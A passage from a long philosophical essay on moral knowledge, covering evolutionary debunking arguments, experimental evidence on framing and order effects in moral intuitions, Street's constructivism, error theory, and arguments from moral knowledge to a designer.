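But a social cause of a belief can also be a way of learning something. In 1789 Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved as a child, published his autobiography, which went through many editions in Britain. Readers who already thought suffering was bad learned how much of it the slave trade caused. The spread of books helps explain why they changed their minds, and it also explains why their new belief was better supported than the old one. But they learned ordinary facts about ships and plantations from Equiano, not that suffering matters,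 and a debunker will ask how they knew that suffering matters.

Moral progress is therefore better evidence that people can improve at applying their principles than that they can perceive which principles are true. It is also hard to measure without assuming which values are correct, since philosophers would presumably also have called the change progress if their societies had converged on honour and conquest instead.

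### Moral knowledge as ordinary knowledge

Perhaps moral knowledge requires no special power. Timothy Williamson takes this view in *Good as Usual* (2025), which Clarke-Doane summarises. Williamson holds that people often state mind-independent moral truths and know many of them, and he treats this as ordinary knowledge. For example, a nurse who sees a colleague bullying a patient relies on her eyes, memory and experience of people to tell that the patient is frightened. On a view like Williamson's, she needs no extra faculty to know that the colleague is behaving badly. Williamson also does not think moral properties are especially mysterious, since he holds that nearly every meaningful description corresponds to some property.

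This is a good answer to anyone who says that people cannot know right from wrong until they can explain how they do it. The nurse can recognise fear without a theory of how she does so. The answer is less effective against a debunker who has evidence that ordinary moral judgement goes wrong. Slave owners could also draw on observation, memory and long experience of people, and many of them concluded that their slaves were content and that slavery was right. Listening to the slaves could have corrected the first mistake, but Williamson needs to explain what would have corrected the second.

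Clarke-Doane accepts that realism of Williamson's sort is probably true, and even "cheap", but thinks it gives realists less than they wanted. He uses Moral Twin Earth to illustrate his complaint that knowing what you *ought* to do leaves open what to do when another community's version of "ought" favours something else. Williamson might reply that knowing what you ought to do just is having settled what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settling" is a matter of fact, the other community will have its own version of settling too, and the question will come up again. If settling means forming an intention, then a commitment has closed the question, rather than knowledge alone.

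He also suggests that people may not need moral knowledge to make decisions. Someone who sees a child drowning has to know that the child is in danger and that she can reach him. She doesn't also have to know that saving him would be good, and there would be something wrong with her if she stopped to check. This is convincing for emergencies, where hardly anyone is in doubt, but less so for a case like that of a woman who discovers that her friend is cheating an employer. She may know all the ordinary facts and still wonder whether it would be wrong to say nothing.

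## How reliable moral intuitions prove when tested

A woman who discovers that her friend is cheating an employer may have a strong intuition that she ought to say something. Nobody can directly measure how often such intuitions are right, because any test would have to use some moral belief as its standard.

Researchers look for signs of error that they can recognise without knowing the right answer. They test whether people's verdicts stay the same when the wording changes or a week goes by, and whether different people agree. Someone who calls an act wrong one week and the same act permissible the next was mistaken at least once. But consistent answers can also be wrong, and a whole society can agree on something false. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, accept that such research can reveal unreliability but cannot show that moral judgements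 are reliable. They add that how much error is too much depends on what is at stake.

### Wording and order

In the best-known test, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% preferred the first programme. A second group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Only 22% preferred the first programme when told that 400 people would die under it.

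McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments on wording of this kind, with 49,564 participants. In studies that gave each wording to a separate group, the average effect was half a standard deviation. For a yes-or-no question that would otherwise divide people evenly, that is roughly the difference between 40% and 60% saying yes. But journals are more likely to publish striking results, and when the researchers corrected for this, their estimate fell to 0.22 of a standard deviation, or about 45% against 55%.

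About 85% of these results came from the disease problem or close variants of it, so they may be weak evidence about everyday moral judgement. But the effect was nearly as large in the few studies with no lives at stake. Some critics also deny that the two descriptions are equivalent. A reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would give her a good reason to prefer that programme to one under which exactly 400 die.

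Other experiments change the order in which people consider cases. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman used versions of the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, the only way to stop it is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average, they rated diverting the boxcar at 3.2 if they read that case first, but at 4.2 if they had just read about a more direct killing. The rating for pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

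### If reordering changes a fifth of the answers

Suppose that reversing the order of two cases would change 20 out of 100 people's verdicts on one of them. Assume that the order is morally irrelevant and that one of the two possible verdicts is correct. Each of those 20 people would then be wrong under one of the two orders, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts given across both orders would be wrong, or 10%. At least ten of the 100 people would therefore be wrong under one order or the other.

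The remaining 80 people might be right both times or wrong both times. The overall error rate could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 90%, and we can't tell from the experiment where in that range it lies.

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, uses studies of framing effects to defend moral intuitions. In one study she discusses, a man sells a car and lies to the buyer about a defect. Of the participants who read first about a buyer who was a stranger, 88% judged it worse to lie to a friend, compared with 66% of those who read first about a friend. Across the effects she collected, the average difference was about 20 percentage points, so she estimates that about 80% of verdicts would have stayed the same under a different framing. She tentatively suggests that this is reliable enough for people to trust their intuitions until they find a reason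 not to.

But a verdict can stay the same and be wrong. The 80% figure may also be too high, because most of these studies compare separate groups of people. If 35 people in a hundred would switch from yes to no and 15 from no to yes, half would change their verdict, but the totals would differ by only 20 points. McDonald and colleagues also deny that we can infer from a difference between groups how likely a particular person's judgement is to depend on the wording. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that researchers need to test the same people under both conditions, and they did so for four types of framing.

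People also change their verdicts when they judge the same dilemma twice. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas, then asked them again about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of the verdicts moved from one side of the scale to the other, and slightly more than half of the participants reversed at least one. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 7% of all answers were wrong.

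These people might have changed their minds for good reasons, so the researchers asked them a third time. Those who had already reversed a verdict were more likely to reverse one again, which we would not expect if they had thought the problem through and settled it. People who said that reflection or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. Some of the rest may have been careless clicks.

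### Whether philosophers do better

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of cases affected professional philosophers about as much as other people, although philosophers who use imaginary cases in their work might be expected to judge them more consistently. In their later study, they compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. When the disease problem and a similar one were worded in terms of people who would "die", 79% of the philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 32% when the wording was "be saved". The figures for the others were 83% and 43%.

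The researchers asked half the participants to think about other ways of describing each case and made them wait fifteen seconds before answering, but this didn't reduce the effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems did no better than the rest. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two boxcar cases the same rating when they read Switch first, compared with 56% when they read it second.

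The order of the cases may reasonably affect people's judgments, because thinking about the first may teach them something about the second. Someone who has just considered pushing the hiker may notice for the first time that diverting the boxcar also kills an innocent person. This is plausible for beginners, but 77% of the philosophers already knew these problems, and it is hard to see what they would have learned.

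The results for general principles were more reassuring. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases seemed to affect whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. With one order, 62% accepted it, and with the other, 46% did. In the larger study, the figures were 59% and 62%, too close to indicate an effect of order.

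Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested expert ethicists and laypeople for five biases. Only the wording of a disease-style problem clearly affected the ethicists. Laypeople were also more willing to divert a shark when the question mentioned the five swimmers this would save than when it mentioned the fisherman it would kill. Across all five biases, however, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

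Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends ethicists' use of thought experiments against such findings. One point in their favour is that philosophers normally spend months on a case and argue about it with colleagues who are quick to point out inconsistencies. A questionnaire with a fifteen-second delay does not test that process. But this is a reason to trust the conclusions philosophers reach after long argument, not the intuitions they start with.

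Demaree-Cotton points out that researchers mostly study dilemmas, where the right answer is hard to see. Using trolley problems to measure the reliability of moral intuition may be like using optical illusions to measure the reliability of eyesight, since illusions show how eyes can go wrong but not how often they do in ordinary life. She also reports that, outside morality, wording has less effect on people who already hold strong views. Similarly, it is hard to think of any wording that would persuade most people to approve of torturing a child for fun.

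### Disagreement between cultures

People in one society may all be sure of a moral verdict that people in another reject. If the question has only one right answer, at least one society is wrong, but its error may come from false beliefs about non-moral facts rather than from faulty moral intuitions. Europeans who executed women as witches believed that witches killed children and cattle by magic. Their worst mistake was about what the women had done, and they could have made it while holding ordinary views about murder.

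In *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, Horn (2014) thinks the most serious threat to realism comes from what he calls fundamental disagreements, roughly those that do not rest on a mistake about something else. He rejects several popular arguments from disagreement against realism, but argues that a particular kind of disagreement would prevent people from having justified beliefs about objective moral facts.

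It is hard to be sure that a moral disagreement is fundamental. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who studied the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s, reported that their children played roughly with captured birds, often breaking the birds' legs, and that adults did not seriously object. He looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain, but found none. The Hopi and Brandt's readers therefore seemed to disagree about how much a bird's pain matters. But an outsider could easily have missed a relevant belief, and it isn't obvious that Brandt's own society treated birds any better.

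Cultures also share some moral judgments. In 2020, a team led by Edmond Awad published the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem. In every country, more people accepted diverting the trolley than pushing a man in front of it, although the proportion who accepted each act varied considerably. The survey of 60 societies found similar agreement about the value of cooperation.

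Agreement is strong evidence when people have reached their views independently. Ten newspapers that print the same agency report provide little more evidence than the report alone. A debunker will say that humans' shared evolutionary history would have led them to agree on some moral questions whatever the truth was.

### Slavery and confident error

John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", commanded slave ships in the early 1750s, after his religious conversion. He prayed regularly and examined his conscience in a diary. By his own account, he had no scruples about the slave trade at the time. In 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning it. He had seen the chains and the crowded holds more than thirty years earlier, so new information about the ships can hardly explain why he changed his mind.

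Newton's earlier view was common. Slavery existed in many societies for thousands of years, and few of the writers whose work survives condemned it outright. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, was one who did. Surviving books give a biased picture, because enslaved people wrote very few of them. Many enslaved people resisted or ran away, though a person can object to being a slave without objecting to slavery. In ancient Rome, people who gained their freedom often bought slaves.

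We can infer that there has been widespread moral error without settling whether Newton's second opinion was the correct one. If there is an attitude-independent fact about whether slavery is wrong, either Newton's contemporaries who approved of it were mistaken or most people today are. Either way, millions of people have been confident of a false moral belief. This is more worrying than the experiments on wording, because these people were judging a practice they lived with every day, not answering a trick question about an unfamiliar case.

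The example also suggests which intuitions to distrust. Most people who defended slavery in print belonged to groups that profited from it, and they seldom had to listen to the people it harmed. Someone who finds that one of her intuitions is convenient for her and harmful to people she never hears from has good reason to re-examine it.

### Sorting intuitions by their causes

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, hopes to identify untrustworthy intuitions by studying what produces them. In a well-known version of the Push case, the only way to save the five people is to push a large man off a footbridge. Most people think this is wrong, although it has the same result as diverting the trolley. Greene scanned people's brains while they considered such cases and found more activity in areas involved in emotion when they thought about close, physical violence. Our ancestors could push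 one another off ledges but had no railway switches, so natural selection might have given people a strong aversion to pushing someone but not to flipping a switch. Greene and Peter Singer conclude that we should not trust the aversion to pushing.

Newnham (2019) writes in *A Critique of Evolutionary Debunking Arguments in Moral Philosophy* that Greene extends this argument to *deontological* moral theories. These theories hold, roughly, that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Greene thinks that philosophers who defend them are inventing reasons for what are really emotional reactions. He thinks his argument does not affect *consequentialist* theories, which judge acts by their results.

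Greene's psychological account is open to question. If emotion leads people to object to pushing and slower reasoning leads them to approve of it, people who are rushed or distracted should object more often. Taken together, experiments on such dilemmas show a slight effect in that direction, but it is too small to distinguish from chance.

The philosopher Selim Berker objects that the neuroscience would add almost nothing to Greene's argument even if it were correct. Suppose brain scans show that people object to pushing because the violence is close and physical. To conclude that the objection is untrustworthy, Greene also has to assume that closeness makes no moral difference, which no scan could show. Someone who already believes this can dismiss the objection without knowing which part of the brain produced it.

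Berker's point also applies, in a weaker form, to the research on wording and order. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* observes that calling a factor morally irrelevant is itself a moral claim, but that some factors seem irrelevant on a very wide range of moral theories. Hardly anyone thinks that an act can become wrong because it comes second in a questionnaire. Physical contact is nearly as easy to dismiss as irrelevant, since most people who object to the push would say they object to using the man's body to stop the trolley, not to touching him.

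Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results help separate these two factors. Some of their participants read a third case, in which pulling a lever drops a person through a trapdoor into the path of the boxcar. His body stops it, but nobody touches him. The average ratings were 5.3 for pushing, 4.5 for the trapdoor and 3.7 for diverting the boxcar. Physical contact therefore seems to explain about half the gap between pushing and diverting. Greene can fairly say that an experiment has revealed this influence on people's judgements, which they may not have noticed and would not endorse. The other half of the gap reflects the distinction between using someone as a means and harming him as a side effect. Deontologists think this distinction matters, and only a moral argument could show they are wrong.

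Greene's way of sorting intuitions also fits badly with the evidence on stability. People's verdict against pushing, which he distrusts, hardly changes with the order in which they see the cases, while their verdict on diverting the trolley changes a good deal. The more stable verdict could still be false. But consequentialists who use order effects to cast doubt on deontologists' intuitions are themselves relying on the less stable verdict.

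This research supports caution about particular kinds of intuition. An official choosing between two medical programmes should describe each in terms of both lives saved and lives lost, and if her preference changes with the description, she should not rely on that preference. But experiments of this sort cannot measure how accurate moral intuitions are overall.

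## Giving up attitude-independent moral facts

If realists cannot explain how anyone knows attitude-independent moral facts, one response is to stop believing in such facts. Koon treats moral realism as four claims: moral language means what it appears to mean, people who make moral claims express beliefs, some moral claims are true, and their truth doesn't depend on minds or language. Someone who thinks realism makes moral knowledge impossible can reject any of these. Expressivists reject the second and hold that "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval, much as a boo does. Error theorists reject the third. Street rejects the fourth and hopes to keep both moral truth and moral knowledge.

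### Street's constructivism

Street thinks that things are ultimately valuable because creatures value them, and that nothing was valuable before life began. On her view, *Humean constructivism*, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they have this reason "withstands scrutiny" from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons.

Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, explains the view with Street's example of two simple creatures. One values only its own survival and the other only its own death. Neither value is mistaken, because neither creature has any other value to judge it by. Suppose each finds a poisonous plant. The first has a reason not to eat it and the second has a reason to eat it, even if neither knows it is poisonous. So a creature with a single value can still be wrong about what to do, because it can be wrong about which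 actions serve that value.

People can also be mistaken by holding a judgement that doesn't fit their other values. Suppose a man thinks the suffering of foreigners matters less than that of his neighbours. If he would give up this judgement after comparing it thoroughly with everything else he values, it is false now, even if he never makes the comparison.

Street has to explain what it takes for a value to withstand scrutiny without saying that kind values pass and cruel ones fail, because that would be a moral truth independent of anyone's attitudes. She appeals to what it takes to value something at all. In Greif's example, Joe says he absolutely must be home before midnight and knows that he can get there only by catching the last train, but he sees no reason at all to catch it. According to Street, this means that Joe doesn't really judge that he must get home, just as having no children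 means that someone isn't a parent. It doesn't mean that he has broken a moral rule.

Values can also conflict. If Joe wants a long and healthy life but also enjoys smoking, he has to give one up. Street thinks he should start from the value he holds more strongly, because it is more fully his own. Greif objects that someone who puts the weaker value first is still valuing something, though perhaps badly, so this rule doesn't follow from what valuing is. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises the further difficulty that people with conflicting judgements may turn out to have no reason to do anything open to them. But a woman who judges equally firmly that she must stay with her sick father and that she must go to work surely has some reason to do each.

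### Why the coincidence disappears

Street accepts that natural selection led people to think it is bad to break their bones. A realist has to explain why this belief, which selection would have produced whether or not it was true, matches an independent truth. Street doesn't have to, because she thinks there is no such truth. In her view, selection, culture and other causes gave people their values, and breaking a bone is bad for them because that judgement withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other values.

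Similarly, it is no coincidence that most English speakers know what "spoon" means, because their use of the word determines its meaning. One speaker can still get a word wrong, just as one person can be wrong about her reasons. Street can also accept whatever causes scientists eventually find for human values, whether biological or cultural, since on her view those causes need not have helped people detect independent truths.

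Street's theory still requires her to know that a person's own values settle what that person has reason to do. According to *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a Harvard course handout, this claim needs an intuition about reasons to support it, although Street says she relies only on intuitions about what counts as valuing. Suppose Ann judges that Ben must get to Rome immediately, and flying is the only way. By Ann's standards, Ben has a reason to fly, but it doesn't follow that he really has one. If Ann judges that *she* must get to Rome, Street thinks it does follow that she has a reason to fly. The natural explanation is that Ann's values have an authority over her own life that they don't have over Ben's. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the meaning of "judge".

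A debunker can therefore ask how Street knows it. If it is true whatever anyone thinks, there is at least one attitude-independent truth about reasons, but if it is true only because her own values support it, it may not be true for someone whose values don't support it. Street has much less to explain than a realist who believes in hundreds of independent moral truths, but her position begins to resemble Enoch's, which also rests on a single assumption about value. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, concludes that we can learn little from evolution about which theory of this kind is correct.

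Constructivism might also seem to refute itself. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin was a realist who believed that some reasons are independent of everyone's attitudes. That belief might have withstood scrutiny from the standpoint of his other judgements, in which case constructivism would seem to count it as true. According to *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post about Street's reply to Dworkin, she answers that the belief could not withstand this scrutiny, because a realist who asked where his values came from would run into her Darwinian dilemma. This answer will satisfy only people who already accept her debunking argument.

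### The ideally coherent Caligula

The hardest case for Street is an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to torture people for fun. He knows all the facts, including what his victims feel, and has thought about them carefully, but none of his other values gives him a reason to stop.

Kantian constructivists deny that such a person could exist, because they think anyone who values anything is committed to respecting human dignity. Realists think he could exist but would be wrong to act on his values. Street thinks he could exist and would have a reason to torture people. Dworkin found such implications so repugnant that he thought we should prefer realism even if realists can't explain moral knowledge.

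*Objectivity and Truth* lists four replies from Street:

- Probably no actual human being has values as coherent as Caligula's.
- If we imagined him in full detail, the verdict would seem less strange.
- His reason to torture gives the rest of us no reason to approve, and we can still condemn him.
- We would be entitled to stop him.

The first reply is reassuring about most cruel people, because their other values often conflict with what they do. But John Newton regularly examined his conscience while he commanded slave ships and found nothing wrong, so a person can go a very long time without correcting conduct that conflicts with his other values.

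An example from Derek Parfit helps test the second reply. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes a version in which his preferences change at midnight. He books an agonising operation for Tuesday, and when Tuesday comes he bitterly regrets it. His earlier and later selves are in conflict, and he seems irrational. Suppose instead that he doesn't mind pain at all while Tuesday lasts. His choice now seems odd but not foolish. The details do matter here, but they help because they remove the person who minds the pain, whereas Caligula's victims still mind theirs however fully we imagine him.

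The last two replies are correct but incomplete for realists, who want to say that Caligula is mistaken as well as that other people may oppose him. A commenter on the blog exapologist (2013) suggests that Street would separate moral reasons from a person's reasons overall. She could then agree that torture is *morally* wrong while holding that Caligula has most reason to do it. Many realists will find this no better, because they think the wrongness of torture is a reason for him to stop.

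Cutter finds it obvious that torturing cats for fun would be wrong even in a society where everyone approved of it and would still approve with full information and perfectly coherent values. Some anti-realists can agree by saying that "wrong" refers to whatever *we* actually disapprove of. We disapprove of torturing cats, so it is wrong in that society too. Cutter replies that on this view, if our own society had approved of it, we would have spoken truly in saying "Torturing cats is not wrong," but he thinks we would have been mistaken.

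This is a strong reason to reject Street's conclusion, but it makes the problem of moral knowledge harder. If Caligula can be mistaken after perfect reflection, so can anyone else. A realist then has to explain why she should expect her own reflection to lead her to the truth when Caligula's did not.

### Why morality feels objective

In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch argues that people who think they are relativists probably aren't. He uses a joke about a child who is glad he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's disgusting. The joke is funny because there is nothing wrong with eating spinach if you like it. But if a woman said she was glad she didn't grow up in a slave-owning family, because she would then have approved of slavery, nobody would laugh. This is apparently because we think slavery would have been just as bad if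 she had approved of it.

Levy and Weinshtock Saadon (2023), in *Evolutionary debunking of (arguments for) moral realism*, accept for the sake of argument that morality seems objective, and ask why it does. They favour an explanation from the philosopher Kyle Stanford. Suppose an early human liked sharing food the way people like ice cream. She would have no complaint against those who didn't share, and they could take advantage of her. If she felt that *everyone* had to share, she would avoid people who refused and look for partners who felt the same way. Selection could therefore favour people who experienced morality as binding on everyone, whether or not it was.

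If this is right, the feeling of objectivity is poor evidence that morality is objective. Levy and Weinshtock Saadon conclude that neither realism nor its denial should count as the default view that the other side has to refute.

Their argument is more limited than Street's or Joyce's, and it avoids some of the usual replies. Torturing cats seems wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, and the argument gives us a reason to doubt that this is good evidence that it is wrong independently of our attitudes. It gives us no reason to doubt that torturing cats is wrong. A third-factor explanation that assumes survival is good doesn't help here, because survival could be good in a way that depends on our attitudes.

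However, it relies on a particular evolutionary story, and Arnon Levy had earlier helped show in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* how uncertain such stories can be. It is also unclear how objective morality seems to most people. In experiments that Goodwin and Darley published in 2008, people were much more likely to say that there is one right answer about robbing a bank to pay for a holiday than about abortion. Levy and Weinshtock Saadon also acknowledge that if moral facts are natural facts that affect what people believe, a realist may be able to explain just as simply why morality seems objective.

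### Error theory and moral scepticism

Suppose Enoch is right that people who call something wrong mean that it is wrong whatever anyone thinks. If nothing is wrong in that way, their claim is false. This view is *error theory*, which the philosopher J. L. Mackie defended in 1977. When Europeans stopped believing in harmful magic, they concluded that there were no witches, not that a witch was a woman whose neighbours disliked her. Error theorists think we should likewise conclude that nothing is wrong, rather than redefine "wrong" in terms of people's attitudes.

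But people sometimes keep a word after giving up a false belief about what it describes. Someone who thinks the earth is flat may believe that "up" is the same direction everywhere. When she learns that the earth is round, she doesn't conclude that nothing is up. Street can say that "wrong" is like "up", so we can stop believing that moral facts are independent of our attitudes and still use the word. It is hard to decide which comparison is better, because people may not have a definite view about what would follow if moral facts depended on attitudes.

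*Moral scepticism* is the view that we cannot know which moral claims are true. Unlike error theorists, who think there are no moral facts for our beliefs to describe, sceptics in this sense think that there are such facts but that we formed our moral beliefs without access to them. Some of those beliefs may still be accurate.

Debunking arguments support scepticism more directly than error theory. Levy and Levy, in *The Debunking Challenge to Realism*, describe a version of Joyce's argument that discredits moral truths themselves, on the ground that they explain nothing. But planets that have never affected anyone's beliefs presumably exist. To reach error theory, a debunker needs a further reason to think there are no moral truths. Joyce now claims only that his evolutionary argument leads to scepticism.

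Both views would change everyday moral reasoning. As an error theorist, the woman who discovers that her friend is cheating an employer can still ask whom the fraud will hurt, whether her friend would forgive her for reporting it and whether she could live with having said nothing. But she can't conclude that silence would be wrong. The thought that silence isn't wrong shouldn't comfort her either, since on her view nothing is wrong. In his earlier work, Joyce suggested that people might keep moral talk as a useful fiction that helps them resist temptation. It is doubtful that this would work well for someone who remembered, when they could gain by cheating, that the rule against it was made up.

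If she is a sceptic, she can believe that there is a right answer, notice when two of her moral beliefs contradict each other, and work out what a principle would imply. But if she thinks her moral sense is no better than chance, she has no reason to expect that what seems right to her is right. In practice she would probably do what an error theorist does and decide based on what she cares about.

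### Whether caring is enough

Some people think caring is all anyone ever needed. You don't usually ask why you should care about a friend in pain, but you could ask why you should care about a moral law written into the universe. If you learn that evolution made you care about your friend, that explains your concern without discrediting it, because you weren't relying on a theory about moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes.

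People who take this view can still correct themselves. In one well-known survey, people offered about as much money to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds as to save 200,000. Someone who learns this may decide to give more weight to numbers, because she cares about the birds and not the feeling she gets from helping them.

Critics answer that this changes the subject, because they were asking what people have *reason* to do, not what they care about. They say Harry's desire for chocolate ice cream is a fact about Harry, just as having four legs is a fact about a table, and neither fact creates a reason for anyone to do anything. Slave owners cared about their incomes, and we can explain why, but it doesn't follow that they had good reason to keep slaves.

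Parfit held that if there are no objective truths about reasons, nothing matters. *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016) collects philosophers' responses to him. One of them, Street, agrees with him that there are truths about what matters and that we have some idea of what they are.

Street seems right that things can matter without mattering independently of everyone's attitudes. A child's pain matters to the child and to her mother, and the mother would have no less motive to comfort her if she became convinced that it mattered in no other way. The charge of changing the subject is fair against anyone who says this is all realists ever meant by "wrong", but it is weaker against someone who thinks that realists meant something more and that we can do without it.

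In most moral arguments, people can appeal to values they share. Olaudah Equiano's readers already thought that suffering was bad, so Street, like a realist, can say that those who had accepted the slave trade were mistaken. Caligula holds no such value. A realist could not persuade him either, but unlike Street, she could still say that he was wrong about what he had reason to do.

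## The argument from moral knowledge to a designer

Someone who wants to say that Caligula is mistaken, and that people know he is, can give up naturalism instead of realism, as many theists recommend. These theists agree with Street that unguided evolution would have left people with little knowledge of attitude-independent moral facts. But they think people plainly have such knowledge, so they conclude that something probably guided evolution.

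In *Might God Help Explain Moral Knowledge?*, Baggett (2023) describes theism as a possible "defeater-defeater". Evolution seems to undermine moral beliefs only if nobody was directing it, and biology does not require that assumption. A God who directed evolution could have made sure that at least our firmest moral convictions were true. This may protect a theist's moral beliefs from Street's argument, but it gives a naturalist no reason to change her mind, because the possibility that a God directed evolution is not evidence that a God exists.

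### From Swinburne to Crummett and Swenson

In 2004, the philosopher Richard Swinburne offered a short argument for God's existence from moral awareness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that basic moral truths are necessary and that their existence does little to support theism. He finds it more surprising that anyone is aware of them. Many animals help others of their species without moral beliefs, so evolution could have produced helpful creatures who never thought about right and wrong. Swinburne considers this weak evidence by itself and combines it with several other features of the universe that he thinks are more likely if God exists.

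Mark Linville, who gave the example of the deferential wolf, argued in 2009 that naturalists will struggle to find a plausible evolutionary account on which moral beliefs are warranted. Angus Ritchie argued in 2012 that expressivists can explain why people make moral judgements but deprive morality of its objective authority. He added that philosophers who keep that authority have trouble explaining how people became able to judge correctly, unless a being such as God controlled the process.

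Smith (2009), in *Atheism and Moral Scepticism*, defends only part of this argument. Smith argues that atheists should regard all their moral beliefs as unwarranted, and that theists don't have the same reason to. Atheists who agreed would have to give up some favourite arguments, such as that a good God would not allow so much suffering. But they could perhaps still argue that theists' *own* moral beliefs are hard to reconcile with a good God, since that doesn't require atheists to have any moral beliefs.

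Crummett and Swenson argue that naturalism leads to moral scepticism, so people who are sure they have moral knowledge should reject naturalism. A naturalist can answer, as Moore might have, that she is more certain of her moral knowledge than of any rule against believing in happy accidents. Crummett and Swenson allow that this may make her position rational, but they also argue that her explanation is still worse than the theist's, because a theist can account for moral knowledge without a happy accident. Some atheists partly agree. Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 4)* quotes Erik Wielenberg's admission that "our old friend theism" might seem to need much less luck than his own view does.

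### McKay's premises

Noah McKay set out a more detailed version in 2023. His evidence, which he calls K, is that some humans have reached, or could reach, a body of moral belief that is largely accurate and covers most of the moral questions in everyday life. He calls the hypothesis he opposes N. It says that the universe was not the work of an intelligence willing and able to give humans accurate moral intuitions. His argument goes roughly like this:

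1. If N is true, the truth of a moral intuition has nothing to do with its usefulness.
2. If its truth has nothing to do with its usefulness, it also has nothing to do with why people ended up with that intuition.
3. In that case, it is very unlikely that our intuitions closely match the moral truth.
4. K is true only if they do closely match it.
5. So K is very unlikely if N is true.
6. K is very likely if N is false.
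7. So, other things being equal, K makes N less probable than its denial.

McKay then moves from the denial of N to theism, which he considers the most defensible view on which N is false.

Ethical naturalists dispute the first premise because they think moral facts can have effects. The second premise relies on McKay's claim that if N is true, only biology and social convention can explain the content of our intuitions. He adds that a convention cannot be the original source of moral insight. If people adopted the convention because it was useful, its truth played no part. If they adopted it for moral reasons, they already had some moral intuitions, which also need explaining.

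The third and fourth premises are hard to make convincing together. McKay admits that "closely" is vague, and invites readers to interpret it in whatever way makes the fourth premise true. Suppose people can reach mostly accurate beliefs from a mixture of good and bad intuitions by noticing conflicts between them, as Bentham did when he weighed his disgust against the suffering the law caused. K would then require only a loose match between intuitions and truth, and a loose match is easier to get by luck. If McKay insists on a tight match, the third premise becomes easier to defend, but the fourth becomes doubtful.

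The third premise is also stronger than most debunkers need. Joyce thinks an evolutionary explanation removes our reason to trust our moral beliefs, whereas McKay thinks that if N is true, most of them are probably *false*. He needs a claim this strong to compare probabilities, because we can't say that a designer makes K more likely unless we can say how likely K is without one.

### How far the numbers move

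The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a simpler version: humans have objective moral knowledge; if God did not exist, they probably would not have it; so God probably exists. The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. If a lottery is fair, Ann probably won't win it, but if she does win, we can't conclude that someone probably rigged it. We also need to know how likely someone was to rig the lottery before it was drawn, and how likely a cheat was to choose Ann.

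To do the same for moral knowledge, let K be the simpler claim that humans have largely accurate moral beliefs, and suppose that theism and naturalism are the only options. Suppose K has a probability of 0.6 if theism is true and 0.05 if naturalism is true. These values, which are only illustrative, make K 12 times as likely on theism as on naturalism.

Someone who starts out 10% confident that theism is true can picture 1,000 possible universes, 100 with a God and 900 without. Humans have largely accurate moral beliefs in 60 of the 100 and in 45 of the 900. Of those 105 universes, 60 have a God, so accepting that humans have largely accurate moral beliefs should raise her confidence in theism to about 57%.

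The result changes a great deal with the lower number. The table keeps the probability of K given theism at 0.6.

| Probability of K given naturalism | Theism after starting at 10% | Theism after starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 57% | 11% |
| 0.15 | 31% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 1% |

In the last row, K is equally likely on both views, so it changes nobody's confidence. Moral knowledge, however impressive, supports theism only if it is more likely on theism than on the other view. The strength of that support depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so 0.06 and 0.005 would have the same effect as 0.6 and 0.05.

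The probability of theism before considering the evidence also matters. Crummett and Swenson imagine that an important document disappears from a locked safe, although security footage shows that nobody opened it. A flying spaghetti monster whose limbs can pass through steel would explain the theft, but nobody should believe in one. If the probability that the monster exists were one in a million before the theft, evidence 12 times as likely if it exists as if it doesn't would raise that probability to only about 12 in a million. Crummett and Swenson think that theism is far simpler and less arbitrary than the monster hypothesis, and that naturalists should therefore at least be open to it.

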